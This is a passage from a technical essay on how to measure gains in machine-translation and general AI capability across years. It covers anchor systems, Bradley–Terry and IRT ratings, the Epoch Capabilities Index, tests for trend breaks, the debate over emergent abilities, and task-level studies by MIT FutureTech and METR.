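| Anchor | 80 | 72 |
| Best system that year | 85 | 86 |
| Lead over the anchor | 5 | 14 |

The winning score rose by only 1 point, but the winner's lead over the anchor rose by 9, which is the better estimate of the gain. The anchor can't have got worse, so its fall of 8 points must come from harder texts, stricter raters or chance. The evaluator doesn't need to separate the effect of the texts from that of the raters.

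The correction adds random error because each of the two leads it compares has its own error. With 384 segments in each test and the spread found in the WMT26 ratings, each lead has a standard error of about 1.17 points. The standard error of the gain is 1.17 × √2, or 1.66, and the 95% interval runs from 5.7 to 12.3. If the 2025 winner is still available, using it as the anchor and having raters compare it directly with the new system on the 2026 texts is better. That leaves only one lead to estimate, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points instead of 3.3. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar and colleagues say evaluators must re-rate all relevant earlier systems whenever they add a new one, which makes human evaluation a recurring cost.

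Graham and colleagues removed the problem of changing raters by having crowd workers rate both years' translations in one experiment. On a 100-point scale for accuracy, the best systems' average rose from 54.0 to 56.0. The newer system, which served as the anchor, scored 8.3 points lower on the 2012 texts than on the earlier ones, so the corrected gain was 10.3 points. The correction was 14.9 points for Czech–English but only 2.3 for English–French, so applying the average to every pair would have given wrong results for both.

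Graham and colleagues' anchor may have been trained on the 2007 texts and references, which had been public for years by the time of the experiment. If so, it would score too high on the old test, making the correction, and therefore the gain, too large. The ratings fell by similar amounts for Czech–English and Spanish–English (14.9 and 11.1 points), but BLEU fell by 27.3 and 12.9. Memorised Czech–English references could produce that pattern, although Graham and colleagues suggest that harder texts affect some language pairs more. An anchor trained before either test appeared could not have memorised the references.

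An anchor needs downloadable weights, as does an LLM judge used in a long series. According to the WMT26 plan, all of the previous year's entries in the "constrained" category, which is for smaller open models, can be downloaded, so anyone can run them on later tests. Human translations make poor anchors because different people write them each year.

Using an anchor assumes that harder texts lower every system's score by the same amount. If the new test requires something the anchor can't do, such as following a glossary, every modern system's lead over it grows, and part of the measured gain comes from better instruction-following. Scoring two or three anchors of different kinds checks the assumption. If one anchor's score falls by 8 points and another's by 2, no single correction is right for all systems.

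Pass rates need a different calculation because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose an anchor passes 80% of the 2025 texts and 60% of the 2026 texts, and a new system passes 90% of the 2026 texts. Adding the anchor's 20-point drop to the new system's score would give it 110% on the 2025 texts. Odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate, avoid this problem. The anchor's odds fell from 4 to 1.5, a factor of 2.67. Multiplying the new system's odds of 9 by 2.67 gives 24, which is a pass rate of 96%. Analysts usually take the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, which has no upper limit and lets them add and subtract instead of multiplying and dividing.

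Evaluators can also calibrate the raters. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), raters for every language also scored a shared set of 1,000 machine translations into English, comparing each with an English reference. A team that scores this set lower than another team does is probably stricter. Reusing such a set every year would reveal changes in strictness, but not in the difficulty of the test texts. This method also assumes that raters apply the same standard when they compare two English sentences as when they compare a translation with a foreign source.

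### Turning preferences into ratings

A rater who can't decide whether a translation deserves 75 or 85 may still find it easy to say which of two translations is better. *FiRE* (2026) had annotators compare translations from six systems in all 15 possible pairs. It attributes their strong agreement to this task being simpler and less ambiguous than giving absolute scores.

The Bradley–Terry model converts such preferences into one rating, *r*, for each system:

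P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Software finds the ratings that best reproduce the observed wins, often counting a tie as half a win for each side. Equal ratings mean a win rate of 50%. The higher-rated system's win rate is 62% with a gap of 0.5, 73% with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. Many leaderboards multiply the ratings by about 174 to match the Elo scale from chess, on which a gap of 100 points means a 64% win rate.

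The gap between two systems' ratings is the log-odds that one beats the other, so a shared opponent, or anchor, can link results from two years. If the 2025 winner beat the anchor in 60% of comparisons, its rating is 0.41 above the anchor's. If the 2026 winner beats the same anchor in 75%, its rating is 1.10 above. The gap between the winners is then 0.69, so the model predicts that the newer one would beat the older one in 67% of comparisons, even though nobody has compared the two directly. Without a shared system, the two years' ratings can't be linked because they have no common zero.

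When translations are compared in pairs, a win counts the same whether the losing translation reversed the meaning of a doctor's opinion or misplaced a comma. A system could win 90% of comparisons because its translations are nearly always slightly more natural, without saving a translator any time. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar and colleagues preferred scores partly because people find an average easier to interpret than a rating estimated by a model.

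Bradley–Terry also has no term for the difficulty of the texts. On easy texts, good and mediocre systems often produce equally good translations, so win rates move towards 50% and rating gaps shrink. Two systems can therefore appear to converge because the organisers chose easier texts.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Item response theory (IRT) includes that missing term. Its developers wanted to compare students who had taken different exams, so it estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students at the same time. For translation, the basic formula is:

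P(system passes text) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, *b* is the text's difficulty and *a* is the slope, which determines how sharply the text separates strong systems from weak ones. A system whose ability equals the text's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% with a slope of 1 and 88% with a slope of 2. According to *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), language researchers have mainly used IRT to find which test items are hard and which separate models, and more recently to choose smaller tests.

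IRT can link two systems that have never taken the same test. Take three systems and two tests, each made of equally difficult texts with a slope of 1:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 27% | not tested |
| Middle system | 88% | 12% |
| New system | not tested | 50% |

In log-odds, the old system is 1 unit below the old test's difficulty and the middle system is 2 units above it, so they are 3 units apart. The middle system is 2 units below the new test's difficulty, and the new system is level with it. The new system is therefore 5 units above the old one and 4 units above the old test's difficulty, so it would pass about 98% of the old test. In practice, software fits all the scores at once. The predictions stay the same if the analyst adds the same number to every ability and difficulty, or stretches the scale while reducing the slopes to match. The analyst therefore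 has to fix two points on the scale, as Celsius does with the freezing and boiling points of water.

The method suits verification rules, which give each text a pass or a fail. Other translation scores must be converted first. Zouhar and colleagues point out in *Last Translation Benchmark* that one version of COMET gives most translations between 60% and 80%, so a curve from 0% to 100% would fit its scores badly. An evaluator could instead count a translation as a pass if raters find no major error in it.

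### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses IRT to put general AI models on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They used average benchmark scores instead of results on single questions, which developers often don't publish. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

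The late-2026 version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same formula, with a benchmark in place of a text. Models tested on several benchmarks link them, as the middle system did above. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how far the model is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. The software estimates a range of plausible values for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are set at 130 and 150 to fix the scale.

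An ECI point doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points on a benchmark. A rise from 140 to 150 increases the expected score on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, from 39% to 59%. On the puzzles of ARC-AGI, which has the same estimated difficulty but a steeper slope, the increase is from 25% to 72%. Epoch AI says that only differences between models are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. ECI scores can shift slightly when Epoch adds models or benchmarks, so every value in a series should come from the same fit, not from web pages saved in different years.

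None of the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* appears to be a translation test. Most cover mathematics, programming, puzzles, computer use or general knowledge, and the closest to translation are tests of fiction comprehension and creative writing. A higher ECI therefore doesn't show that a model translates better. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, and Microsoft Translator couldn't take most of the tests. An evaluator can use the same formula to build a translation index but has to supply translation results.

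### When one ability is not enough

Bradley–Terry and the standard IRT formula give each system a single number, which assumes that one ability underlies all the texts. Anchors need a similar assumption unless the mix of texts stays the same. A system that is strong in some languages and weak in others breaks it. In this example, neither system changes between the years, but the mix of languages does:

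| | German texts | Thai texts | 2025 test (two thirds German) | 2026 test (two thirds Thai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90% | 50% | 77% | 63% |
| System Y | 50% | 90% | 63% | 77% |

Y appears to gain 13 points and overtake X. Using X as an anchor makes the error worse, because X's fall looks like an increase in difficulty, and correcting for it raises Y's apparent gain to 27 points. An IRT model with a single ability score also fails. If it were fitted to equal numbers of German and Thai results, it would assign X and Y the same ability and both languages the same difficulty, so it would predict a pass rate of 70% in all four cases and be off by 20 points in each.

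Ho and colleagues found that some general models did better or worse on particular benchmarks than their overall ability predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The predictions were still fairly good overall, explaining on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

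For translation, the safest approach is to build a separate scale for each language pair, and for each domain if there are enough texts. The evaluator can then average the gains over the same pairs every year, with fixed weights. They can add new languages to the average once there are results for them from two years. Comparing predicted and actual scores will show which systems don't fit the scale.

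### What to record

A series of evaluations needs fewer corrections when less has changed from one to the next. *To Ship or Not to Ship* could draw on 2.3 million rated sentences from 4,380 systems because the researchers had kept the same settings and pool of raters throughout.

WMT's records are less uniform. To compare its MQM ratings from 2022 to 2024 for *REBEAL*, Kim and colleagues had to reconcile different names for the same error types and remove errors that the organisers had planted to check raters' attention. Without a record of which errors were planted, they would have counted those errors against the translations.

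Missing details about prompts and settings also make scores hard to compare. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch suspected different settings but couldn't identify the cause, because evaluators often don't report their prompt or temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. If a comparison used one evaluator's score for one year and the other's for the next, the difference could look like ten points of progress or decline.

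The minimum record for a translation series is:

| Record | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Every translation, with its source text and any reference |
| Model | Exact version, date of the run, temperature and reasoning settings |
| Prompt | Full wording, including any glossary or style instructions |
| Metric | Exact version and, for an LLM judge, its prompt and settings |
| Human ratings | Instructions, screen layout, and each rating with an anonymous rater number |

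The evaluator should also store a copy of each anchor's weights and the software needed to run them. Otherwise, if the developer withdraws the download, the evaluator won't be able to run the anchor on next year's texts.

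## Deciding whether a gain was a sudden jump

With several years of results on one scale, an evaluator can see how quality rose as well as how much. A jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the same period. A faster slope is a lasting increase in the yearly gain. Suppose the best system's score rose by 2 points a year until 2023 and then did one of two things:

| Year | Jump | Faster slope |
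|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 60 | 60 |
| 2022 | 62 | 62 |
| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 75 | 69 |
| 2025 | 77 | 74 |
| 2026 | 79 | 79 |
| 2030 (forecast) | 87 | 99 |

Tests run only in 2023 and 2026 would show a 15-point gain whether the score jumped once or started rising faster. The forecasts for 2030 are 12 points apart, because the score goes back to gaining 2 points a year after a jump but gains 5 points a year on the faster slope.

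An evaluator can separate the two cases in four steps:

1. Fit a trend to the scores from before the suspected jump.
2. Convert the new gain into years of progress at the old rate, and subtract the years that actually passed.
3. Test whether a trend with a break in it fits the scores better than one without.
4. Repeat the analysis with another metric, and separately for each group of languages or texts.

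### Counting years of progress

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes how the group measured sudden advances in technologies such as ships. In its example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early. Subtracting the five years that passed keeps a long gap between measurements from looking like a jump.

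In the table above, the 11-point gain in 2024 equals 5.5 years of progress at the old rate, a surplus of 4.5 years. If the evaluator linked the two tests through an anchor system, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, the true gain is between 7.7 and 14.3 points and the surplus is between about 3 and 6 years. In the other column, the 5-point gain in 2024 gives a surplus of 1.5 years, but its interval of 1.7 to 8.3 points includes the usual gain of 2. A single year's result can't show that the yearly rate has changed. AI Impacts waits for two surprising gains in a row before treating the faster rate as the new trend.

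Errors in the old rate also change the surplus. If the true rate before 2023 was 3 points a year instead of 2, the surplus shrinks to 2.7 years, and if the rate was 1 point a year, the surplus grows to 10 years. On a saturated test where scores rise by 0.1 points a year, even a 2-point gain would count as 20 years of progress. AI Impacts therefore calls a surplus "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend.

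AI Impacts calls a surplus of ten years substantial and one of a hundred years large. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events with a robust surplus of more than a hundred years on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less robust ones. These counts don't show how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have had one. The thresholds are also too high to be much use with WMT's results, which go back only to 2006, and a surplus of just three years would matter to someone planning a career in translation.

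### Testing for a break in the trend

In the third step, analysts compare a single straight line through all the scores with two lines, one for each side of a possible break. Two lines always fit at least as well because they have more parameters to adjust. Analysts therefore use measures such as AIC and BIC, which penalise each extra parameter, or check which model better predicts later scores left out of the fit.

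The analyst also has to decide whether the two lines must meet at the break. If they must, the fit can show a steeper slope but not a jump. Otherwise, it can show either.

Jumps are usually easier to detect than faster slopes. In the example, a straight line through the jump column is 3.3 points too high in 2023 and 3.3 points too low in 2024, more than the 2.3-point margin of error on each score. A straight line through the faster-slope column is never off by more than 2.1 points. Six yearly tests would probably reveal the jump but couldn't reliably distinguish the faster slope from steady progress at nearly 4 points a year.

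### Google's neural system of 2016

The best-known candidate for a jump in translation is Google's switch from phrase-based to neural translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports BLEU scores on WMT's 2014 test:

| | English–French | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system from 2014 | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| Best earlier neural system listed, one model | 39.2 | 20.6 |
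| Best earlier neural system listed, eight models combined | 40.4 | none listed |
| Google's neural system, one model | 39.9 | 24.6 |
| Google's neural system, eight models combined | 41.2 | 26.3 |

Google's best French score is 4.2 points above the phrase-based system but only 0.8 above a neural system that other researchers had already described, so it was a small step for anyone following research. The German result looks more like a jump, since none of the earlier neural systems in the comparison had beaten the phrase-based one.

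The paper gives no earlier phrase-based scores on this test, so the gain can't be converted into years of progress. If phrase-based systems had been improving by half a BLEU point a year, the French gain would equal about eight years of progress, roughly six more than the two years that had passed since the phrase-based system. Measured against the earlier neural system, the gain would equal less than two years of progress at the same rate.

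Google also had people rate its existing phrase-based service, the new system and human translations side by side, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. The paper says that the new system reduced errors by about 60%. But the raters didn't count errors, and the published percentages are the share of the gap between the old system and the human translations that the new system closed. The last column below shows how much it reduced the shortfall from a perfect 6:

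| | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |

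Raters preferred the new system in all six directions, so the improvement appeared in human judgements as well as in BLEU. But they saw only 500 isolated sentences per direction, and judging sentences without context tends to favour machine translations.

The paper also reports a gain in BLEU that did not appear in human ratings. The researchers trained their English–French system further by rewarding it for higher scores on a measure similar to BLEU. This raised its BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. They left this training out of the versions they compared with Google's existing service.

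Google Translate improved suddenly for its users because the company replaced one kind of system with another, but researchers had seen neural systems catch up over the preceding years. An evaluator therefore has to say whether a claimed jump is in one company's product or in the best system anyone has built. A jump in a product can affect translators' work very quickly, but it can often be predicted from research results.

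### How a measure can create a jump

Even if a system improves steadily, some measures of it will rise abruptly. Take a document of 100 sentences, and suppose that errors occur independently with the same chance *e* in each sentence. The chance that the whole document is free of errors is (1 − *e*)^100:

| Sentences with an error | Error-free documents |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

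If the error rate starts at 5% and halves every year, the share of error-free documents rises from 0.6% to 8%, 28%, 53%, 73% and 86% over the next five years. Someone who tracked only that share would see a small gain in the first year and much larger gains in the next three, even though the error rate halved every year. In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult documents, so more documents are error-free than these figures suggest, and the share rises less abruptly.

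The effect on users can still be real. A client who can skip checking only when documents are error-free gains little from the first halving of the error rate and a great deal from the third. Evaluators should use the error rate to judge whether the technology itself departed from its trend, but they may need the share of error-free documents to predict when clients will change their behaviour.

Pass marks have a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a threshold can turn a gradual rise in an underlying score into an apparent cliff. If many translations score just below the pass mark, a small improvement carries them all over it. *Hy-MT3* summarises Tencent's latest gain on 5,000 real-world texts in several ways:

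| | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 83.6 | 91.3 |
| Translations scoring 100 | 25.5% | 40.6% |
| Translations scoring at least 90 | 46.1% | 70.9% |
| Translations scoring below 60 | 7.4% | 2.2% |

The same improvement in translations can be reported as a 9% higher average score, 59% more perfect scores or 70% fewer poor translations. All three figures are correct, but a trend in one can't be compared with a trend in another.

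Percentages are also misleading near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to move. A rise from 90% to 95% is only 5 percentage points, but it halves the number of failures. The odds of passing go from 9 to 19, a factor of 2.11. The same factor raises a pass rate of 50%, where the odds are 1, to about 68%, so the two rises are equal on the log-odds scale.

Steady progress can look faster in the middle of the range of pass rates. A system that gains one unit of log-odds every year might pass 5% of texts, then 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Its yearly gains range from 7 to 23 points, even though its log-odds rise at a constant rate. Converting pass rates to log-odds before fitting a trend removes this effect. The conversion doesn't help with documents that need 100 correct sentences in a row, because their log-odds also rise unevenly when the sentence error rate halves each year. For those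 documents, the evaluator should score individual sentences instead.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued over the same problem in language models generally. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their dozens of examples, GPT-3 models had almost no success at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers or multiplying two-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, when accuracy rose sharply. There were similar jumps in how well models converted phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

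*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that such jumps come mostly from the choice of measure. Over 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, used one of two all-or-nothing measures. One gives credit only if the output matches the stored answer exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Under the first measure, a five-digit answer gets no credit if any digit is wrong, so its chance of success is roughly the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fifth power. The chance of an error-free document is calculated the same way.

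Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that small models had a low but real success rate. A small test easily misses this, because a model that gets 0.5% of questions right has a 61% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with a harsher measure.

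The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can make gradual gains look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models assigned steadily higher probability to the correct answer while exact match, BLEU and accuracy stayed near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where an answer is a single choice and small errors can't build up.

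*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to one of the smooth measures, the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to measure how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers. With four options, for example, the score can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 when a model goes from always being certain of the first option to giving every option 25%, without learning anything about the questions. A smooth curve may therefore include improvements unrelated to the task.

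That paper plots ability against a model's loss (its average error in predicting text during training) instead of the model's size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes that paper's conclusion that abilities appear once loss falls past a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains under continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes that changing the measure always makes jumps disappear, and lists French–English translation among its counterexamples.

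*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten of each size with different random starting values. They tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct next word, a continuous measure with no pass mark. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, this probability stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

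The timing of the jumps varied at random between models of the same size, and some smaller models never learned the sequence task. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Each jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version from just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. The choice of measure therefore cannot explain these jumps.

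It is well established that an all-or-nothing measure can make steady progress look sudden, and that some abilities do appear suddenly during training. It is less clear how often abilities appear suddenly in large models and on realistic tasks. Translation scores can rise smoothly even when a model learns individual skills suddenly. An average over thousands of sentences depends on many skills, and if the model learns them at different times, the small jumps add up to a fairly smooth curve.

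### Hy-MT3's 64 added languages

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a claimed jump holds up across measures, prompts and parts of the test. Hy-MT3 shows why checking different parts of the test matters. Its predecessor supported 38 languages, and Tencent added 64 more. These include Welsh, Lao and Somali, but also Swedish, Greek and Hungarian, which have far more training text.

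*Hy-MT3* tests both versions on FLORES and scores them with Tencent's TransRubric and, as a second judge, GPT-OSS-120B. These are the scores for translation to and from Chinese:

| | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added languages, TransRubric | 63.89 | 91.52 | 27.63 |
| Added languages, second judge | 66.37 | 86.59 | 20.22 |
| Main set, TransRubric | 90.42 | 94.06 | 3.64 |
| Main set, second judge | 90.40 | 90.72 | 0.32 |

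The jump in the added languages is smaller under the second judge but still very large. The gain on the main set, which covers 33 languages the old version already supported, almost disappears. FLORES is public, so the model may have memorised some of its sentences, and an evaluator would ideally confirm the result on new texts. But memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole jump, because the developer had only just started to support the added languages.

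The jump is limited to Tencent's models as well as to these languages. On the same test, Microsoft Translator scored 76.4 under TransRubric, already well above Hy-MT2. Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba released in August 2026, scored 91.4 without writing out any reasoning first. The second judge puts it ahead of Hy-MT3, at 88.3. Tencent caught up with other developers, so the best available quality in these languages barely changed.

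A jump in only some languages can raise a broad average and look like general progress in translation. Tencent's overall average covers four benchmarks and rose by 11.8 points under TransRubric and 6.7 under the second judge. One of the four benchmarks covers the added languages, paired with Chinese and English, and it accounts for 56% of the first gain and about 75% of the second.

For someone who translates between Chinese and Welsh with Tencent's model, the change is still large and sudden. But the same languages can't gain another 20 points on this test because their scores are already near 90, so an analyst shouldn't extrapolate from the rise between Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3.

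### Whether general AI progress has sped up

Translation may also have benefited from faster progress in AI as a whole. Epoch AI used its capabilities index to test whether progress had sped up. It took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible dates for a break. For each date, it fitted two straight lines that met on that date. The best fit had a break on 8 April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points.

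The two lines had a better BIC than a single line in about 80% of the datasets that Epoch created by resampling its data. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

Because the lines had to meet, this analysis could find a faster slope but not a jump. Epoch also didn't compare the lines with a curve that steepens gradually, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break. Many people attribute the acceleration to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, but the first of these appeared in September 2024, just after the interval for the break's date ends. A jump in September could explain this mismatch, because lines that have to meet must steepen before a jump to fit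 it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones, mainly those from the following six months. It used four measures: the capabilities index, a mathematics index, the length of programming tasks that models can complete, and the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. These lines showed a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

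WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which made a break hard to detect.

In its latest update, from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier non-reasoning models. Its published trend lines show how much of the reasoning models' lead came from an initial jump and how much from the faster slope. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was 4.7 points above the old one, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the new line was about 18 points above an extension of the old one. Roughly three quarters of the lead therefore came from the faster slope.

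The old rate may be a little too low. Epoch starts the non-reasoning line with GPT-4, which scored about 3 points above that line in March 2023. The next record-holder came nearly a year later and beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points. Starting from a strong model flattens the line. Epoch's earlier analysis, which began in 2021, found an old rate of 8 points a year. Progress since 2024 has been considerably faster than even that rate.

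The index's benchmarks don't include translation, so none of this measures it directly. Epoch also warns that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Translation has no such simple check, so progress in it may not have sped up as much.

Reasoning does seem to help models translate. *Hy-MT3* compares the same models with and without it, using the average over its four translation benchmarks:

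| | TransRubric, without and with reasoning | Second judge, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 86.0 → 92.1 | 81.5 → 82.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.0 → 91.5 | 81.1 → 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.3 → 94.1 | 79.0 → 82.7 |

All three models improve under both judges, but the second judge gives much smaller gains, between 1.3 and 3.7 points. These figures are consistent with a modest jump in translation quality when reasoning models arrived, but they can't show whether quality then improved at a faster rate, because all the models date from 2026. To test that, an evaluator would need to run leading models from each year since about 2022 on the same new texts, then fit the yearly scores with and without a break in 2024.

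## Measuring gains across other text-based work

A rater can check a translation against its source and a summary against the original document, but a reply to an angry customer has no source text, and experienced clerks would each write a different one. For work like this, evaluators usually don't use reference answers and instead ask people who know the job whether they could use the text as it stands.

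Probably the broadest test of this kind comes from the research group MIT FutureTech. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of how well language models do everyday text tasks from across the US economy.

### How the MIT study works

The researchers built the test in four steps:

1. They started from the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. They kept the 11,768 on which, in GPT-4's estimate, a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time.
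2. GPT-5 turned each task into short scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the information needed for a written answer.
3. Five models answered each scenario in at most 700 words. The researchers drew them from a pool of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.
4. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the scenario was realistic, rated the five answers and estimated how long the task would take a person. Nobody told them that the answers came from AI.

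The first wave of results covers 6,648 tasks. The median task would take a person 2.75 hours.

Raters scored answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would probably see them. Scores up to 3 mean somebody would have to redo most of the work, and scores from 4 to 6 mean the answer is useful after editing. A 7 is "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits. An 8 matches an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better. Across all models, 60.0% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27.0% scored 9.

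Raters seem to respond to presentation as well as correctness. One scenario asks for a weekend roster for a hotel with a limit of 760 hours of labour. The good answer that Mertens and colleagues reproduce lists every shift, and the hours add up to 514. The bad one includes an assurance that it meets the limit but no total, and the rater called it confusing and incomplete. Its shifts add up to 402 hours, so it did meet the limit. Raters also catch plain errors. In another scenario, the rater noticed that a tidy restaurant bill charged $6 instead of $3 for half a portion of calamari.

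### Telling gradual progress from abrupt progress

Mertens and colleagues contrast two ways in which AI could take over tasks. In a "crashing wave", models go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a "rising tide", they get somewhat better at almost everything at once. To tell the two apart, the researchers relate success to the time a person needs for the task:

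log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(minutes)

The slope β is the change in log-odds when a task takes ten times as long. This table compares two slopes for a model that succeeds on 60% of 100-minute tasks:

| Time a person needs | Slope of −0.27 | Slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 72% | 93% |
| 10 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 100 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 minutes | 53% | 34% |
| 10,000 minutes | 47% | 15% |

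With the steep slope, the model is reliable on short tasks and mostly fails on long ones. As models improve, the zone between success and failure moves towards longer tasks, and workers whose tasks lie in that zone see rapid change. With the flat slope, the model is moderately good at tasks of all lengths, and a better model does a little better on all of them.

The MIT estimate of the slope is −0.27, so a tenfold increase in task length lowers the success rate by only 6 or 7 percentage points. The slope was almost the same for models released in 2023 and 2024 as for those released in 2025, which means newer models improved on short and long tasks alike. Models with more than 100 billion parameters, by contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

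Progress can be fast even when the slope is flat, because the whole curve can rise quickly. Among the strongest models of each quarter, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year. At that rate, a task would take nearly 11 years to go from 10% success to 90%. If the log-odds rose by 2 a year, it would take just over two years, whatever the slope. The finding that progress is gradual therefore depends on the measured pace as well as the slope.

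Results for the job families with the most writing, and for computing, look like this:

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average task length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours | −0.15 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours | −0.18 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 |
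| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 |

O*NET's arts and media family includes photographers and athletes as well as translators, writers and editors, so its 57.4% is not an estimate for translation. Legal work has the lowest success rate of the 22 families. Its slope is estimated from only 600 ratings and could plausibly be as steep as −0.3, so it doesn't show that models handle long legal tasks as well as short ones. All of these percentages include results from weak 2023 models, and current models would almost certainly score higher.

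### METR's time horizons

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, uses the same kind of curve but gets a much steeper one. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve of success against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their formula to data from METR's original 2025 paper, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as their own.

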